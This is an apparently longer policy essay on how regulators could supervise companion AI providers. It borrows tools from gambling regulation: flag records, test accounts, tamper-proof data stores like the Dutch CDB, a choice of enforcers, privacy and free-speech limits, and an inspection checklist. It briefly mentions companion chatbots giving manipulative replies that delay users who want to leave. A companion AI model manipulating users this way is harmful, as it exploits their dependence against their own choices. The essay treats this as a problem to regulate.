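On 30 June 2026 Britain's Gambling Commission announced that Petfre (Gibraltar), Betfred's online arm, would pay £900,000 in place of a fine for breaching Code 3.4.3. According to the Commission's *Petfre (Gibraltar) Limited Public Statement* (2026), after Petfre's system flagged an account for review, it would not flag that account again for seven days. When one customer passed a deposit threshold, staff contacted them and decided to take no further action. The customer then deposited and lost another £17,900 within 24 hours, and nobody intervened.

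Most of the failures lasted from 31 October 2023 to 24 June 2024. But Petfre also lacked a clear definition of its strong indicators of harm, and an automated process for acting on them, until December 2025. That was about 18 months after the Commission inspected the company in May and June 2024.

Petfre had a monitoring system, a review process and staff who contacted customers, so an inspector who checked only that these existed would have been satisfied. The inspector would have needed to follow individual accounts from day to day to notice the gap.

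### Records, outcome tests and independent data

To follow accounts in this way, a supervisor of companion AI would need a record of every flag. It should show when and why the system raised the flag, who reviewed it, what they did and what happened to the user afterwards.

The reason for the flag matters as much as the response. The Gambling Commission's *QuinnBet (Gibraltar) Limited Public Statement* (2026) describes a customer the system flagged for time spent playing. Staff looked mainly at the customer's finances and decided to "continue to monitor". A regulator that only counted completed reviews would have counted this one as a success. A companion AI provider could make the same mistake with the student who talks to his companion until 4 a.m. It might check his messages for suicidal thoughts, find none and close the case without considering how long he spends talking.

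A provider's records of flags can't reveal the users it missed, so the supervisor also needs to test the service from outside. For *Accessing Responsible Gambling Information from Casinos* (Morelli, Gunnigle and colleagues, 2025), researchers posed as customers and phoned six American casinos twice each to ask about responsible gambling. Staff conveyed some general understanding of it in only 2 of the 12 calls, although most of the casinos were legally required to train staff to help with such requests. The study was small and covered one area, but it cost little and tested something that a training policy could not have revealed.

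For companion AI, inspectors could run test accounts for several weeks, using them late at night, mentioning missed classes, and deleting and reinstalling the app. If a provider says its detector catches 80% of users who behave this way, it should flag about 40 of 50 test accounts. If it flagged only 25, chance would not plausibly explain the shortfall. Inspectors would have to vary the scripts so that the provider couldn't learn to recognise them. Where a service checks ages, they might also need false identity documents. Chambers and Partners' *Gaming Law 2025* (2025) describes a Dutch proposal to let the gambling regulator use false identities.

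A supervisor needs data that the company can't alter before sending. The Gambling Commission (2026) found that the operator NetBet had included inaccurate information in its regular returns, one of several failings that led to a £650,000 settlement.

### The Dutch Control Database

Dutch law requires each online operator to maintain a Control Database, a secure store that the regulator can read directly. Kansspelautoriteit's *Specifications for the remote gambling data safe (the CDB)* (2023) requires operators to extract data as soon as they record it and store it in the database within 30 minutes. The data must stay there for at least 12 months in a form that neither the operator nor the regulator can change. Each batch has a digital fingerprint linked to the previous batch, so a missing or altered file would break the chain.

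Kansspelautoriteit's *Data model for the remote gambling data safe (the CDB)* (2023) lists the records that go into the data safe, which cover deposits, withdrawals, limits, game sessions, complaints and the operator's interventions, along with each player's date of birth and current risk class. A pseudonym that only the operator can link to a person replaces the player's name. The regulator can require the operator to reveal a limited number of identities in special circumstances, such as a fraud investigation. The data is still personal, since someone who knew a player's date of birth and a few large deposits might recognise that player in the data.

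With these records, a supervisor could find every player whose deposits suddenly tripled and check how soon the operator responded. Comparing operators is harder because they name most risk classes themselves, so one company's "high risk" may be another's "medium". Each operator also assigns its own pseudonyms to players, which makes it difficult to follow a player from one site to another.

The database has also been slow to become useful. Focus Gaming News' *Dutch regulator intensifies supervision of gaming operators' control databases* reports that automated checks found possible shortcomings at every active licence holder. By October 2025 operators had corrected the problems found in a July review, according to SBC News' *KSA* (2025), though a few still needed attention. In April 2025, three and a half years after the market opened, Kansspelautoriteit (2025) published the first monitoring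 report in its series to use the database. The database is less useful to outsiders. The 2024 evaluators could not see the player data, and Dialogic's *Dataverzameling en deling voor onderzoek naar kansspelen* explains that the regulator can't readily share it with researchers.

### What a companion AI database could leave out

A similar database that included conversations would be extremely sensitive, and a supervisor could do much of its work without them. The table lists what a less intrusive version might contain.

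| Subject | What the supervisor would see | What would stay out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | A random code and an age band | Name, date of birth, contact details |
| Use | Hours per week; number of nights with use after midnight | Exact times; names and types of character |
| Spending | Monthly total; upgrade offers made after a flag | Card and bank details |
| Risk | Level on a scale set by the regulator; date and broad reason for the flag | Messages; guesses about diagnoses |
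| Response | Type and date of each action; result of the follow-up | Notes of what the user told staff |
| Complaints | Subject, date and outcome | The user's own account |

Even the fact that someone has expressed suicidal thoughts is highly sensitive, so providers could report flags for suicidal thoughts only as totals. Weekly updates would be enough, because the supervisor would check the provider's system, while the provider would remain responsible for helping each user.

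The database also wouldn't need to cover everyone. In the hypothetical service with a million users, it could include the 57,500 flagged users and a random 1% of the rest, about 67,000 people. The supervisor could use the random sample to look for people with obvious warning signs whom the provider had not flagged. This check would miss anyone whose difficulties appeared only in their messages, so the supervisor would still need test accounts and independent surveys.

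### Who should enforce the duty

Four kinds of enforcer could use this evidence, but they differ in how much of it they can obtain.

| Enforcer | What it can see | How fast it can act | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing body | Whatever the licence requires, including continuous records | Weeks for an order; often years for a fine | Needs a licensing law; closing a service could hurt its users |
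| Consumer or online safety regulator | Complaints, and documents it demands from companies | Sometimes weeks for an urgent order; longer for an investigation | Rarely has continuous data |
| State attorney general | Complaints, and documents obtained by subpoena | Months to bring a case; often years to finish it | Usually acts after a suspected breach |
| Private claimant | The user's own conversations, and internal documents if the case gets far enough | Usually years | Reaches only cases in which someone sues |

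Licensing bodies can act quickly when they order changes. The Dutch regulator gave Hillside, which runs Bet365, four weeks to correct its checks on whether players could afford their gambling. Focus Gaming News' *Dutch gambling regulator tells Bet365 operator to up its duty of care* reports that Hillside risked a fine or the loss of its licence if it failed. Britain's Gambling Commission can also suspend a licence. CMS's *Gambling Commission targets software suppliers and operators in latest enforcement round* describes how it did so with the software supplier Spribe.

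The threat of closure would be less credible against ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use for things besides companionship. Closing a dedicated app could also be dangerous, because users might lose their companions overnight. A licensing body would therefore need milder powers, such as stopping new sign-ups, advertising or in-app purchases until the provider fixed a problem.

Other regulators can intervene without a licensing system. Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to Replika's use of Italians' data in February 2023, but didn't fine its developer, Luka, until 2025, when it imposed a €5 million penalty. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, to explain how they earn money from companion chatbots and how they test them for harm. Such orders can produce useful evidence, but that evidence describes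 a company at one moment, and a user's dependence may take months to develop.

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows the limits of an attorney general's position. Forty attorneys general wanted nine privacy and safety conditions attached to the sale. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the standard contract the company filed on 5 November contained none of them. Any such protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as the court's order approving the sale. A licensing body could have imposed these conditions before the company had any users.

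Private lawsuits can uncover conversations and internal decisions that no regulator routinely sees, and they can compensate a family. But they can also end without a ruling on the duty, as Megan Garcia's did. A licensing body, or an online safety regulator with similar powers, would be the best enforcer for a duty that depends on noticing gradual change, because enforcing it requires continuous records. Lawsuits could then deal with the serious cases that supervision failed to prevent.

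### Privacy and health data

The most obvious objection to the duty is that it would require companies to search intimate conversations for signs of dependence. EU data protection law allows companies to process health information only under specific exceptions, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest and includes safeguards. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the same restrictions can apply to information that reveals sensitive details indirectly.

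A score indicating that someone is psychologically dependent would probably count as health data. An EU duty of care would therefore need a law authorising and limiting such scoring, because users can't give explicit consent merely by accepting general terms and conditions.

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, applies mostly to healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it usually doesn't cover companion apps. Washington State's My Health My Data Act is broader and covers health information that a company infers from other data. A provider could therefore need different permissions for the same detector in different states.

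Supporters of a duty can reply that the provider's systems already process every message to answer it. Many American companion laws also require providers to look for suicidal thoughts. The additional intrusion would depend on what else providers looked for, how long they kept the results and who saw them. A law could forbid providers to use risk scores for advertising or pricing, and require them to delete old scores. Otherwise, a bankrupt provider's list of its most dependent users could attract a buyer that needed to raise revenue.

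These limits would not satisfy someone who confides in a companion precisely because nobody is checking. A provider could rely only on usage logs and direct questions unless the user agreed to more monitoring. It would miss some people, but that may be acceptable when the warning sign is late-night use and there is no immediate danger.

### Free speech in the United States

American providers could argue that some duties violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, holding that games are protected speech. A companion's conversation might seem to deserve at least as much protection.

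In May 2025 the judge in the Setzer case said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, and never gave a final ruling.

Two decisions by the federal appeals court in San Francisco suggest which duties would be easiest to defend. In 2024 the court blocked a California rule that made online companies assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful content, because it required the companies to give opinions about speech. In 2025 the court let most of California's law on addictive social media feeds for children stand while the case continued, but blocked a provision on displaying the number of "likes".

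Rules about what a companion says, such as New York's ban on flattering minors, are therefore likely to be the most vulnerable. A duty to keep records, cap purchases or enforce a limit the user has chosen looks safer, because it concerns the company's conduct. A compulsory time limit falls somewhere in between, since it would stop an adult from receiving lawful speech. Reporting rules would be easier to defend if they required companies to report facts, such as the time between a flag and a response, rather than opinions about which conversations are harmful.

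### Adults who choose their attachments

Another objection is that adults are entitled to form attachments that others consider unwise. A housebound widow may prefer her AI companion to the alternatives, and a company has no obvious right to correct her. The High Court took a similar view of Lee Gibson's gambling.

But the judge made an exception for customers who ask to be barred, and a provider could likewise be strictest with users who have asked for help or tried to stop. If the student picks a 1 a.m. cut-off, enforcing it respects a choice he made when he was thinking clearly.

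The farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues showed that continued use isn't always a choice. Removing manipulative replies would make users' decisions freer.

The duty is difficult to apply when a user seems to be deteriorating but insists that they are fine. The provider can ask questions, offer help and stop the companion from reinforcing false beliefs. A compulsory limit is much harder to justify unless there is serious danger, and the user should be able to ask for a person to review any limit imposed. The duty would then leave some adults in companion relationships that harm them, as the law already does with human relationships.

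### Foreign apps and models on users' own computers

Strict rules could also push people towards foreign apps that ignore them, or towards open models on their own computers, where no company monitors their use. The Dutch experience with illegal gambling sites suggests that some heavy users might move, but nobody appears to have measured how many companion users would.

Even measuring the movement could be difficult. In 2026 the Kansspelautoriteit investigated an apparent rise in searches and traced it to three gambling providers with implausibly high figures. It suspected that someone had manipulated the figures, and the rise disappeared when it excluded those providers.

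The risk that users will move to unmonitored apps depends on the duty. Few people would leave an app because it let them say goodbye, but many might leave over an identity check or a compulsory time limit. Suppose a duty helped 3,000 harmed users and drove 500 others to unmonitored apps. It would do more harm than good only if those who left lost, on average, more than six times as much as each helped user gained. To make this calculation, a regulator would need to survey former users as well as current ones.

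Governments have some influence over foreign apps through app stores, payment companies and advertising platforms. Blom and colleagues recommend similar pressure on the businesses that support illegal gambling sites. None of this would affect a model that someone runs on their own laptop. That user could become just as dependent, but no provider would earn money from the dependence, so one of the main reasons for the duty would not apply.

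### An inspection checklist

The Gambling Commission ends its public statements with questions for other operators to ask themselves. An inspector of companion AI could use a similar list but ask for evidence with each answer. The signs in the last column are reasons to investigate further and don't prove a breach.

| Duty | Evidence to ask for | Sign of mere formal compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
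| Detect users at risk | Written definition of strong indicators; results from test accounts | A threshold that almost nobody reaches |
| Respond to flags | Time from flag to action in a random sample of cases | Most cases end in "continue to monitor" |
| Handle crises | Scripted tests in which the user refuses help; night-time staffing records | The same hotline number, repeated, with no person available |
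| Limit revenue | Every offer and purchase after a flag, including offers by the companion | Promotional emails stop, but the companion keeps selling |
| Remove manipulative design | Product test results; a sample of replies to goodbyes | A policy against manipulation, but replies that delay people who want to leave |
| Evaluate results | Users' wellbeing after several months, with a comparison group | Counts of messages sent; fewer hours reported as recovery |
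| Protect users' data | Logs of who opened risk scores and when the provider deleted them | Marketing staff can see the scores |
| Allow appeals | A sample of contested decisions, with reasons | Staff never reverse a decision |
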